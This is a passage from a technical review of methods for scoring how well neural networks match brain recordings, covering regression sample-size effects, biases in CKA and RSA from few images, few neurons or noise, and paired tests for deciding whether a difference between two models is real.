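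Without noise, σ² is 0.4 for model A and 0.1 for model B. The errors are equal when 0.4(P − 201) = 0.1(P − 11), so B has the lower error above about 265 images. If the noise has the same variance as the signal, σ² is 1.4 for A and 1.1 for B, and B has the lower error only above about 900 images. With enough images, B could predict the neuron much better in both cases, but noise makes its 200 weights harder to estimate.

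The table shows the share of the signal's variance that each model predicts on new images, corrected for noise in the test responses.

| Training images | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no noise | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B, no noise | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Model A, noise equal to signal | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Model B, noise equal to signal | −3.59 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

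A negative value means that predicting the neuron's average response for every image would have been more accurate. With 500 noisy training images, A seems far better than B, but B is far better with 3,000. Dividing by the noise ceiling doesn't help, because it corrects only for noise in the test responses.

When the total number of presentations is fixed, how often experimenters repeat each training image can change which model ranks higher. For a neuron whose noise has four times the variance of its signal (s = 0.5), showing 3,000 images once each puts B slightly ahead, at 0.61 against 0.59. With 1,000 images shown three times each, A leads by 0.58 to 0.54. With 300 images shown ten times each, A still reaches 0.57, while B does worse than simply predicting the neuron's average response. In the experiment behind *Only Brains Align with Brains*, participants saw each training clip three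 times and each test clip ten times.

More images can even increase a model's error. Belkin and colleagues also derive the error when there are fewer images than features. In that case, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and least squares takes the smallest. Without noise, B's error is 0.65 with 100 images but 2.26 with 190. The error becomes infinite when the number of images is close to the number of features, then falls again as more images are added, a pattern called double descent. This may explain the high errors that Canatar and colleagues saw after averaging, since averaging can leave a layer with about as many features as training images.

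Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty removes the peak and helps large models most. In the toy case, using the best penalty for each model moves the two crossings from about 265 and 900 images to about 170 and 560. The ranking still depends on the number of images, and these crossings fall within the range of real experiments, from 135 textures in a widely used set of V1 and V2 recordings to as many as 10,000 photographs per person in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

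### Prediction error, component by component

The features of a real layer are correlated, and some vary far more than others, so counting them doesn't show how many images a regression needs. Canatar and colleagues apply a theory that replaces the count with the layer's whole spectrum. They split the layer's responses into principal components. Each component has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, its variance across images, and an eigenvector, its pattern across images. They then measure $W_i$, the share of the variance in the brain responses that follows that pattern. The expected error, as a share of the total variance in the responses, is

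$$E(P) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(P), \qquad E_i(P) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{P\lambda_i + \kappa}\right)^2$$

Two quantities in this formula belong to the whole layer. With α as the ridge penalty, to keep it apart from the eigenvalues, they are the solutions of

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{P\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{P\lambda_i^2}{(P\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

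The term $E_i$ is the fraction of the brain variance on component i that the regression still misses after P training images. It starts at 1 with no images, and κ sets how large $P\lambda_i$ must be for it to fall. Apart from the factor 1/(1 − γ) that all components share, 83% of the error remains when $P\lambda_i$ is a tenth of κ, 25% when it equals κ, and 1% when it is nine times κ. The regression therefore needs more images to learn weaker components, which have smaller $\lambda_i$.

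The score depends on the eigenvalues, the $W_i$ and the number of images, P. The regression learns the components in order of their eigenvalues, $W_i$ is how much of the brain's variance component $i$ can explain, and P determines how far down that order the regression gets. A layer scores well with few images if the brain variance lies on its strongest components. A layer whose brain variance lies on weaker components may need thousands of images to score well, but it may eventually overtake the first.

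The toy case follows from the same theory if M components have equal eigenvalues and the variance that the model can't capture lies on directions with an eigenvalue of zero. With more images than features and no penalty, κ becomes zero and γ becomes M/P. The error is then the uncaptured variance times P/(P − M), which is almost the same as the exact formula.

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 32 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks. They treated each of 516 layers as a separate model of V1, V2, V4 and IT, and trained the regressions on 60% of the images. The formula predicted the measured errors with an R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2. The recordings from V1 and V2 covered only 135 images, and the theory works best with many images.

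They also found that, among the ResNet-18 layers they compared on IT, one late layer had the lowest error with few training images and the highest with many. The best layer can therefore depend on the number of training images, even within a single network. But not every ranking is arbitrary. The order of the 516 layers was similar under Brain-Score's partial least squares with 90% of the images for training.

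The theory assumes that the brain's responses are an exact function of the image, with no noise. In the toy case, noise has the same effect as variance that the model can't capture, so real experiments probably need more images than the theory implies. A direct check is to fit every model on a quarter, half and all of the training images and plot the scores. If the curves are still rising at different rates with the full set, a larger experiment could change the ranking.

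### Equal errors that come from different places

The sum over components also shows how two models can reach the same score in different ways. Canatar and colleagues describe the errors $W_iE_i$ with two numbers. The radius R is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the dimension D is the number of components over which the error is effectively spread. The total error is always

$$E = R\sqrt{D}$$

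Suppose two models each fail to explain 40% of the total variance. If the first misses 10% of the total on each of four components, its R is 0.2 and its D is 4. If the second misses 0.4% on each of a hundred components, its R is 0.04 and its D is 100. The two models would tie in a ranking, even though the first model's errors are fewer and larger.

The 516 layers showed a range of combinations of R and D at similar errors. For example, a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50, but fewer components accounted for its errors. Canatar and colleagues had expected more variety, but all the networks fell within a limited region of R and D. It isn't clear whether this comes from the networks or from a constraint in the mathematics.

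They also used the theory to explain why one layer predicts better than another, by combining the eigenvalues of one with the $W_i$ of the other and computing the resulting error. For IT, late layers had lower errors than early ones mainly because their components matched the brain's responses better. For V1, early layers had lower errors because of their eigenvalues, and this held with either layer's $W_i$. A similar swap between a trained and an untrained ResNet-50 showed that training improves the match to IT by aligning the components with the brain, since exchanging the eigenvalues had little effect on the error.

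### Whether scores mainly reward high dimensionality

If the eigenvalues matter so much, a network might score well just because its variance is spread over many components. The usual measure of this spread is the effective dimensionality,

$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three components with equal variance give an ED of 3. If they carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance, the ED is 2.2. In the toy case, model A has an ED of 10 and model B an ED of 200.

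Elmoznino and Bonner measured the ED of 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, mostly ResNets, using 10,000 photographs. They scored each layer on the monkey IT recordings with 3,200 images. Layers with a higher ED predicted IT much better. This held among untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. It also held when they compared the same layer across different networks, so neither depth nor the number of artificial neurons can explain it. The results were similar for an object-selective area in four people, and weaker in other areas. They found no such relationship in monkey V1, possibly because the pictures were simple textures.

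Elmoznino and Bonner attribute this partly to chance. A network with many strong components is more likely to include the ones the brain uses, even if its training did nothing to make it brain-like, and a regression can pick those out and ignore the rest. In their simulations, this effect dominates when networks differ a lot in ED and all overlap with the brain to some degree. ED hardly matters when networks have similar EDs and differ mainly in how well their components match the brain's. They also point out that a high-dimensional network should predict the brain better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional, so we can't infer the brain's ED from that of the best-predicting network.

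Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, draw the harsher conclusion that the search for high scores has led the field to rediscover general properties of linear regression instead of learning about the brain. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. High ED fits their argument because it can help a regression whatever the features mean.

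Elmoznino and Bonner think high ED is more than an artefact. Networks with a higher ED were also better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 pictures of each, a kind of learning a visual system has to do. The relationship between ED and the match to IT also appeared with RSA, which fits no weights, so quirks of regression can't be the only cause.

The main evidence against a general advantage for high ED comes from Canatar and colleagues. Using all the activations of their 516 layers, they found no strong correlation between ED and prediction error in any of the four areas. When they averaged the maps over positions, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done to compute ED, the correlation appeared in IT and V4. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. ED computed from averaged maps measures how many kinds of feature a layer detects, while ED computed from all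 the activations also reflects how those features vary across the image.

Conwell and colleagues also found no correlation between ED and how well their varied trained networks matched the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that ED isn't comparable across architectures, because details such as normalisation layers change the eigenvalues without changing what a network has learned. Their own comparison avoids this problem by using similar convolutional networks. The reply is reasonable, but it limits their claim, because if ED can only be compared within a family, it can't explain why a transformer outscores a convolutional network.

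The number of features predicts scores even less well than ED does. Kubilius and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of features and IT scores, and only a moderate one with V4 scores (r = 0.46). The swap between a trained and an untrained ResNet-50 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models score well mainly because of high ED. The trained network had the flatter spectrum, and so more usable dimensions, but its advantage on IT came from the directions of its components.

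High ED therefore seems to be a confound among similar convolutional networks, especially in IT, but not the main thing scores measure. Its effect also depends on the number of images. In the toy case, the model with an ED of 200 loses to the one with an ED of 10 until there are enough images. To test whether a leading network ranks first because of its ED, researchers can give it the runner-up's eigenvalues, as Canatar and colleagues did with their layers, and recompute the error. If the lead disappears, it came from how the network spreads its variance, and a different number of images may well produce a different winner.

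## Computing RSA and CKA from few images and few neurons

RSA and CKA fit no weights, so they avoid the overfitting that makes regression scores depend on the number of training images. But small datasets distort them in other ways. With few images, CKA gives unrelated systems high scores, and with few recorded neurons, it gives related systems scores that are too low. Noise in the recordings makes the responses to different images look more different than they are, which changes the RDM that RSA compares. Each distortion can be corrected, but only some distortions can change the order of the models.

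### Unrelated data with a score of 0.95

CKA compares two P × P tables of inner products, $XX^T$ from the layer and $YY^T$ from the recordings. Suppose that X and Y both contain nothing but independent random numbers with a variance of 1. A diagonal entry of $XX^T$ is the inner product of an image's pattern with itself. It adds up M squares, so it is about M. An off-diagonal entry adds up M random products that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only $\sqrt{M}$. If M is much larger than P, the diagonal dominates the table, and $YY^T$ looks the same if Q is large. CKA then finds two tables with a strong diagonal and little else, and scores them as similar. For large P, M and Q, the score is about

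$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{P}{M}\right)\left(1+\frac{P}{Q}\right)}}$$

a formula that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. The table shows what it predicts for 1,000 voxels and two layers, when none of the data contain any signal.

| Images | Layer with 500 features | Layer with 25,000 features |
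|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The wider layer always scores higher. Adding images lowers both scores, but the gap between the layers is larger with 1,000 images than with 100, so using more images doesn't necessarily make the ranking fairer.

Real features are correlated with one another, so counting them overstates the problem. For real data we can calculate the score that chance alone produces. Shuffle the order of the images in the recordings, so that the response to the dog sits beside the layer's activations for the bus, and compute CKA again. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score is exactly

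$$\frac{\sqrt{ED_X\,ED_Y}}{P-1}$$

where $ED_X$ and $ED_Y$ are the effective dimensionalities of the two systems, measured on the same P images. In the toy case of five images, they are 1.23 and 1.88, so shuffled data score 0.38 on average, against 0.94 for the correct order. In a more realistic case, 720 images might evoke voxel responses with an effective dimensionality of 50. A layer with an effective dimensionality of 20 would then get 0.04 by chance and a layer with 80 would get 0.09. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between real models.

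### Leaving out each image's comparison with itself

The chance score comes from the diagonals, so the correction removes them. Let $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ be $XX^T$ and $YY^T$ with their diagonals set to zero, and let $k_i$ and $l_i$ be the sums of their rows. The statistician Le Song and colleagues derived the estimator

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{P(P-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde{K}_{ij}\tilde{L}_{ij} + \frac{\sum_i k_i \sum_i l_i}{(P-1)(P-2)} - \frac{2}{P-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right]$$

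The first term in the brackets multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The other two terms do the work of subtracting the column means, again without using any image twice. Debiased CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

The corrected score ranges from −1 to 1, and its average over all shuffles is zero. In the toy case, it is 0.94 for the correct order, the same as the uncorrected score, because the two systems are alike. The correction matters most when the true similarity is low, as it usually is between networks and brains.

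Ordinary RSA doesn't have this problem. An RDM contains only pairs of different images, and the correlation subtracts each RDM's mean, so the RSA score also averages zero over shuffles. The corrected version of RSA that is equivalent to CKA does have the problem, unless researchers use the debiased form.

### Shuffled and random controls on fMRI and MEG data

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show how much the correction changes results on brain data. They compared two networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with fMRI and MEG recordings from the THINGS project. The fMRI data covered one photograph from each of 720 kinds of object, and the MEG data one from each of 1,854. For each comparison they computed CKA three times: on the original recordings, on recordings with the images shuffled, and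 on a random matrix of the same size.

The random numbers got high uncorrected scores with both networks, and the shuffled recordings scored nearly as high as the real ones. For fMRI responses in V1, the correct image order scored slightly higher than the shuffled order, and for MEG there was no difference. The uncorrected scores also rose from the early layers to the late ones, with or without shuffling. With shuffled images, this rise can only come from the late layers' higher effective dimensionality on these photographs. Without the shuffled control, it could be mistaken for evidence that late layers match V1 best.

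Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. For fMRI data in the correct order, it was small but positive, and it recovered a pattern that many laboratories have reported, in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later layers. For MEG data, it was zero even in the correct order. This may be due more to the data than to the networks, and Murphy and colleagues expect that more data or different preprocessing would help to detect a match.

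Areas of different sizes are hard to compare for the same reason. V1 had 997 voxels on average, and the left-hemisphere face area had 112. With 720 images and a layer of 25,000 features, replacing the voxel responses with random numbers would give a score of about 0.75 for V1 and about 0.36 for the face area. Widening the MEG time window has a similar effect, because each extra time point adds a column for each sensor.

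Murphy and colleagues also shuffled a gradually increasing share of the images. In V1, the similarity to ResNet18's first layers fell as they shuffled more. In an area of the left hemisphere that responds to places, where the debiased score was already near zero, neither the debiased nor the uncorrected score changed, so the uncorrected score there had contained no information about which image evoked which response.

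Murphy and colleagues suggest that uncorrected CKA also responds to some general structure of brain data, because shuffled recordings and random numbers gave different scores. A simpler explanation, based on the formula for shuffled data, is that neighbouring voxels respond similarly, so real recordings have a lower effective dimensionality than independent random numbers and therefore a lower chance score.

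If a paper reports uncorrected CKA and a shuffled control, subtracting the control's score from the uncorrected one gives a rough estimate of the debiased score. If it reports neither a control nor which version of CKA it used, readers can't tell how much of the score is due to chance. Murphy and colleagues found that several papers that used CKA to compare networks with brains, or to train networks to resemble brains, did not specify the debiased version.

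### Wide layers, deep networks and a correction for any measure

Other measures also score wide layers too highly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that Procrustes scores rise with the width of a layer when the number of images is fixed. They also showed that width inflates scores when the two systems do share some signal, and not only when they are unrelated. Their correction works for any measure, because it uses shuffling instead of a special formula. They compute the score for 200 shuffles and take as a threshold τ the value that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

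$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where s is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ is the measure's highest possible value. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything below the threshold scores 0. Suppose a narrow layer scores 0.20 with a threshold of 0.05, and a wide layer scores 0.22 with a threshold of 0.09. After calibration the narrow layer leads by 0.16 to 0.14.

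Reporting only each network's best layer is common and favours deep networks, and the method also addresses this. In simulations with unrelated data, the highest uncorrected CKA score was larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2, and calibrating each pair of layers separately did not fully remove the difference. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the images in the same way for all layers, take the best layer's score, and repeat this with new shuffles to get a threshold for the best score. This corrects for how much selection raises the score when there is no relationship. If many layers match a brain area to some degree, choosing the layer on separate images is still necessary.

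Earlier work had found that vision and language networks become more alike as the language networks become more capable. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 1,024 pictures with captions and 204 pairs of networks, and found that calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language network's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure based only on whether two networks agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. The study involved no brain data, but a ranking of networks by their similarity to cortex could be distorted in the same way when larger networks also have wider layers.

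Shuffling assumes that the images are interchangeable, which isn't true for Brain-Score's IT recordings because they include many views of the same objects. For such data, Gröger and colleagues advise restricting the shuffles so that related images stay together.

### Too few neurons

Debiased CKA is correct on average when two systems are unrelated. When they are related, it is too low if researchers recorded only some of the neurons. The numerator compares network features with neurons in the brain, but the two terms in the denominator compare each system with itself, which includes comparing each neuron with itself. Those self-comparisons always match perfectly, so they make the denominator too large. The effect is large with fifty neurons and very small with thousands.

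Chun and colleagues worked out the size of the error. If the researchers sample m units from the network and Q from the brain, and scale every unit to the same variance, the debiased score is on average about

$$\text{true CKA}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{m}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q}\right)}}$$

where $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the effective dimensionalities that the two systems would have with unlimited images and units. Take two separate samples of 50 neurons from the same brain area, with an effective dimensionality of 100. They represent the images in the same way, so the true CKA is 1, but the expected score is 0.34. To keep the loss from one system below 5%, researchers need about nine neurons for every effective dimension.

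Chun and colleagues point out that debiased CKA is independent of the number of features only when the true similarity is zero. Debiasing corrects for the limited number of images, but when the true similarity is above zero, the score still shrinks if there are few neurons. Murphy and colleagues had earlier presented debiased CKA as a solution to CKA's dependence on the number of features, because it gives zero for random data of any width.

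The remedy is to leave out each neuron's comparison with itself, as debiasing does for each image. Write $y_q$ for the column of responses of neuron q. The corrected version of the brain's term in the denominator averages over pairs of different neurons:

$$H_c(Y) = \frac{1}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{q\neq r} H\left(y_q y_q^T,\; y_r y_r^T\right)$$

The numerator needs no further correction when the two systems have separate neurons, as long as its inner products are averaged over units instead of summed. The term for a network's layer alone also needs no correction for neurons if the researchers use every unit in that layer.

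The corrected score still has a small bias because it divides one estimate by the square root of others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so no formula can remove that bias completely.

### Electrodes in V1, V4 and IT

Chun and colleagues tested their estimator on two monkeys that had viewed more than 20,000 natural images from the THINGS collection. Electrode arrays in V1, V4 and IT recorded from 1,046 sites in one monkey and 960 in the other. In the first test, they split the electrodes within one area of one monkey into two separate sets and compared them, so the true score was 1 on average. Uncorrected and debiased CKA were both far too low and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, even though the test used 2,000 images. The neuron-corrected score was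 close to 1 with very few electrodes.

The corrected similarity between the two monkeys was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT, which provides a reference for judging networks. Both ResNet18 and CORnet-S matched V1 better than IT in absolute terms, but the similarity between the monkeys fell from V1 to IT by about the same proportion. Relative to another monkey, the networks therefore did about equally well in all three areas. The other estimators could not show this reliably. All the estimators gave similar results in V1, but their results stayed well apart in V4 and IT, and the uncorrected and debiased scores were still changing with every electrode included.

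Comparisons with another brain are especially prone to this error, because both recordings lower the score between two brains, while only one recording lowers the score between a network and a brain. Suppose each monkey's area has an effective dimensionality of 50 and each recording has 100 electrodes. Each recording then lowers the score to 0.82 of its true value. If the true similarity is 0.50 between the monkeys and 0.42 between the network and a monkey, the debiased scores are about 0.336 and 0.344. The network would seem to match a monkey's brain slightly better than another monkey does.

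### When missing units change the order of the models

Recording too few neurons from the brain doesn't change the expected order of models under CKA, because the brain's factor in the formula is the same for every model and lowers all scores in proportion. With 50 neurons and an effective dimensionality of 100, true scores of 0.50 and 0.45 become 0.29 and 0.26. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, which makes it harder to detect against chance variation. Correcting the scores restores the gap but, like dividing by a noise ceiling, doesn't make it easier to detect.

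Sampling units from the networks, which researchers sometimes do to save memory, can change the ranking because each network's score shrinks by its own factor. Suppose that one model has a true score of 0.50 and an effective dimensionality of 400, and another has a true score of 0.45 and an effective dimensionality of 20. With 1,000 sampled units from each model and complete data from the brain, the debiased scores are 0.42 and 0.45, so the model with the higher true score ranks second. Using all the units or applying the neuron correction to the models as well prevents this.

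Random projection causes a similar error because each projected feature is a random mixture of units and so acts like a sampled unit. Projecting to 6,862 dimensions preserves distances among 3,000 images to within 10%, but it lowers the score of a layer with an effective dimensionality of 400 by about 3%. This matters little when the gap between models is large, but it is a problem when the gap is 0.01. CKA needs only the P × P table of inner products, so researchers can usually avoid projection by computing that table from the full layer in batches.

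Other measures don't keep the order even when the networks are complete. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that keeps only the strongest principal components of each system, here ten. For component i of one system and component a of the other, let $M_{ia}$ be the squared inner product of their patterns across images, which is 1 if the patterns are the same. The score is

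$$\mathrm{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{a=1}^{10} M_{ia}$$

With few neurons, the estimated components themselves are inaccurate. A strong component roughly keeps its true pattern, but a weak one mixes with components of similar strength until little of its pattern is left. In the simplest mathematical case, one component is stronger than the rest, which are all equal. If its strength is below a sharp threshold set by the ratio of images to neurons, its estimate is almost unrelated to the true component.

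Kang and colleagues used this to build an example in which a ranking reverses. One simulated model matched the simulated brain on its three strongest components, and another matched it on the next three. The second model had the higher true SVCCA score. With 200 images and 30 neurons, the weaker components degraded more and the first model scored higher. CKA weights each component by its strength, and its numerator is correct on average for any number of neurons, so this kind of sampling doesn't reverse the expected order of CKA scores.

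They also propose a method for estimating the true score. It assumes that the strength of the components falls off as a power of their rank, and estimates how much sampling has blurred each one. In simulations with two identical systems, the estimate came close to the true value of 1 with about 20 neurons. On recordings from monkey V2, they used only 20 of the 103 neurons. The estimates were consistently higher than the raw scores, and they reversed the order of some models. The simulations are better evidence for the method than the recordings, because nobody knows the true similarity in V2. The method recovers only the strongest components, so it can't tell apart two models that differ only in the weak ones.

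### Balancing images against neurons

Correcting the average score still leaves chance error, which depends on images and neurons together. Xiong and colleagues analysed this for a distance built from the same three quantities as CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = H_c(X) + H_c(Y) - 2H(K,L)$$

Because it adds the quantities instead of dividing them, this centered kernel distance has an unbiased estimator. With $\varepsilon = 1/P + 1/m + 1/Q$, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to

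$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\cdot\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the images are, so natural photographs need no more data than simple patterns for this purpose.

Extra images eventually stop helping because they barely lower the sum ε any further. With 1,000 images and 100 units from each system, ε is 0.021. Ten times more images would lower it only to 0.0201, while doubling the units in each system would lower it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of images and neurons about equal, as far as the cost of recording allows.

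They used four networks and the three areas of the same two monkeys to test the advice to balance the numbers of images and units. They ranked the pairs of systems by similarity using random subsets of images and units, then compared each ranking with the one from the full data. Balanced subsets reproduced the full-data ranking about as well as, or better than, subsets with roughly ten times more images or ten times more units, but not both. By this advice, an experiment with 1,000 voxels and 100 images should add images, and one with 100 electrodes and 10,000 images should add electrodes. Encoding models are different because they also need images to estimate their weights.

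Unlike CKA, the distance changes if a layer's activations all double in size. Researchers who use it to rank models therefore have to put all the networks on a common scale first, and the choice of scale can affect the ranking. Xiong and colleagues chose the distance because its errors are easier to analyse, but they don't recommend it over other measures.

### Noise and the distances between images

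RSA has a problem of its own with noisy recordings. Noise moves each measured response pattern in a random direction. With many recorded units, nearly all of these directions are at right angles to the line between two patterns, so the noise pushes the patterns apart. Let $d_{ij}^2$ be the true squared Euclidean distance between images i and j, $\sigma_i^2$ the noise variance per unit that remains in image i's pattern after averaging over presentations, and $c_{ij}$ the covariance between the noise in the two patterns. The measured squared distance is on average

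$$d_{ij}^2 + Q\left(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2c_{ij}\right)$$

If the noise is equally strong for all images and independent between them, every squared distance grows by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that ordinary distances are then good enough for a rank correlation. Adding a constant doesn't change a Pearson correlation either. The noise will lower the scores, but it won't favour one model over another.

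If one image has noisier measurements than the others, its distances to them grow more than their distances to each other. In the invented example below, the true distances and model 1 both group the animals together and the vehicles together. Model 2 sets the dog apart from everything else. The last column adds 5 to each of the dog's distances. With 100 voxels, this happens when the dog's noise variance is 0.05 higher per voxel than that of the other images.

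| Pair | True | Model 1 | Model 2 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Dog, car | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Dog, bus | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Cat, car | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Cat, bus | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Car, bus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Model 1 has a correlation of 1 with the true distances, and model 2 has a correlation of 0. With the measured distances, model 2's correlation is 0.80 and model 1's is 0.60. The rank correlation is also higher for model 2, because the noise changed the ranks of the distances.

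Noise often differs between images. Images with fewer presentations have noisier averages. Neurons' firing also varies more at higher rates, so images that evoke strong responses have larger errors. van den Bosch and colleagues suggest taking the square root of firing rates, which makes the noise more even. Images can also share noise, for instance when slow drifts affect images that the person saw close together in time. Shared noise shrinks the distance between those images relative to the others. In a simulation by van den Bosch and colleagues, a noise correlation of 0.5 between two images was enough to change the order of the distances. A model that happened to group the images as the experiment did would score higher because of this noise.

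Noise that adds the same amount to every distance can also be a problem if the RDMs are compared using cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the mean. If noise adds 10 to each true distance in the table, model 1 gets a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the measured distances. A model that predicts the same distance for every pair gets 0.99, because a large constant makes the measured distances nearly equal.

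The correlation distance, one minus the correlation between two patterns, also fails when an image evokes no response. The image's pattern is then pure noise, so its correlation with any other pattern is near 0 and its distance is near 1. Even two images that both evoke no response therefore appear clearly different.

### Cross-validated distances

Researchers who have measured each image more than once can remove the bias. They compute the difference between two images' patterns separately in independent parts of the data, such as different fMRI runs, and multiply the differences from different parts instead of squaring one difference. With N runs, and $\delta^{(a)}$ as the difference between the two patterns in run a, the cross-validated squared distance is

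$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\left(\delta^{(a)}\right)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta^{(b)}$$

Σ is the covariance of the noise between recorded units. This distance is called the crossnobis distance, and without Σ it is a cross-validated Euclidean distance.

The noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in another, so when the differences from two runs are multiplied, the noise cancels on average and only the true squared difference remains. Suppose two images evoke the same response in each of three voxels, so the true distance is 0, and noise alone produces differences of (1, −2, 1) in one run and (−1, 1, 1) in another. Averaging the runs, then squaring and summing, gives a distance of 1.25. Multiplying the runs voxel by voxel and summing gives −1 − 2 + 1 = −2.

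The estimated distances can be negative. If the true distance is zero, the estimates fall evenly on both sides of zero, as Schütt and colleagues explain, so replacing the negative ones with zero would bring back the upward bias. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore advise keeping the negative estimates in the analysis, except for methods that require true distances, such as some visualisations.

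Cross-validation requires the parts of the data to be independent. Responses to single presentations within one fMRI run share noise, so van den Bosch and colleagues usually average them within the run first. Cross-validation also slightly increases chance error, so ordinary distances may separate models better if the noise is even across images.

Noise whitening, which uses the matrix Σ, gives less weight to voxels that are noisy or share noise with their neighbours, so that the distance between two images reflects how reliably the responses distinguish them. The simple version divides each voxel's responses by the standard deviation of its noise. The full version also corrects for noise correlations between voxels, which makes fMRI distances more reliable. Removing the upward bias still requires cross-validation, because the whitened patterns contain noise.

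The choice of distance therefore depends on the experiment:

| Repeated measurements | Noise even and independent across images | Distance to use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cross-validated or ordinary |
| Yes | No | Cross-validated |
| No | Yes | Ordinary, with a correlation that ignores a constant |
| No | No | Neither works |

For the last case, van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a different experimental design. In many large datasets, most images were shown only once, so this case is not rare.

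Debiased CKA may still be usable when the noise is uneven. The extra noise enters a squared distance between two images through each pattern's inner product with itself. Debiased CKA discards those products and keeps only inner products between different images, which noise does not bias as long as it is independent from one image to the next. Uneven noise then affects the brain's own term in the denominator. Xiong and colleagues show that even this term is unbiased with one presentation of each image if the noise is also independent across neurons and the neuron correction is in place. If neurons share noise, as they often do, two presentations of each image are needed to remove the bias. Because this term is the same for every model, a single presentation should be enough to get the expected order of models right on one set of recordings. The exception is noise that images share, such as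 a slow drift, which can still favour a model that groups the images in the order they were presented.

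## Deciding whether a difference between two models is real

Removing bias makes a score right on average, but each experiment still gives a slightly different score. If one network leads another by 0.02, repeating the experiment may reverse the lead. Researchers therefore compare the lead with its standard error, the amount by which it typically varies from one repetition to the next.

### A gap of 0.02 in four people

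Suppose model A scores 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 in four people, and model B scores 0.02 less in each. The means are 0.35 and 0.33. The 95% confidence interval of A's mean runs from 0.14 to 0.56, which contains B's mean. *Only Brains Align with Brains* counts a model as equivalent to the best one if its mean falls inside the best model's interval. By that rule A and B tie, even though A scores higher in every person.

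The interval is wide because people differ in how well any model predicts them, for instance because some recordings are noisier. These differences raise or lower both models' scores together, so they cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

In the example, the covariance is as large as the variances, so the lead doesn't vary, but real leads do. If they were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, their mean would be 0.02 with a standard error of 0.004. The 95% interval for the lead would run from 0.007 to 0.033, and a paired t-test, which divides the mean lead by its standard error, would give p = 0.016. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even when the same data clearly show a difference. Computing the lead within each person and putting the interval around the lead avoids this problem.

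The t-test assumes that the leads follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with only four people. A sign test, which uses only which model won for each person, can't give a p-value below 0.125 here, even though A won every time. Nili and colleagues considered four people too few for any inference about people in general, and compared models by resampling the images instead.

A small, consistent lead may also be unimportant, or it may come from a bias in the score. Uncorrected CKA, for example, favours wide layers in every person, which can produce a lead as consistent as a real advantage. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) recommends setting an indifference margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and testing whether the lead exceeds it. For the four varying leads above, the one-sided p is 0.046 with a margin of 0.01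 and 0.5 with a margin of 0.02. The margin has to come from outside the data under test. For vision networks, a sensible choice would be the typical gap between copies of one network trained from different random weights.

### What a repetition would change

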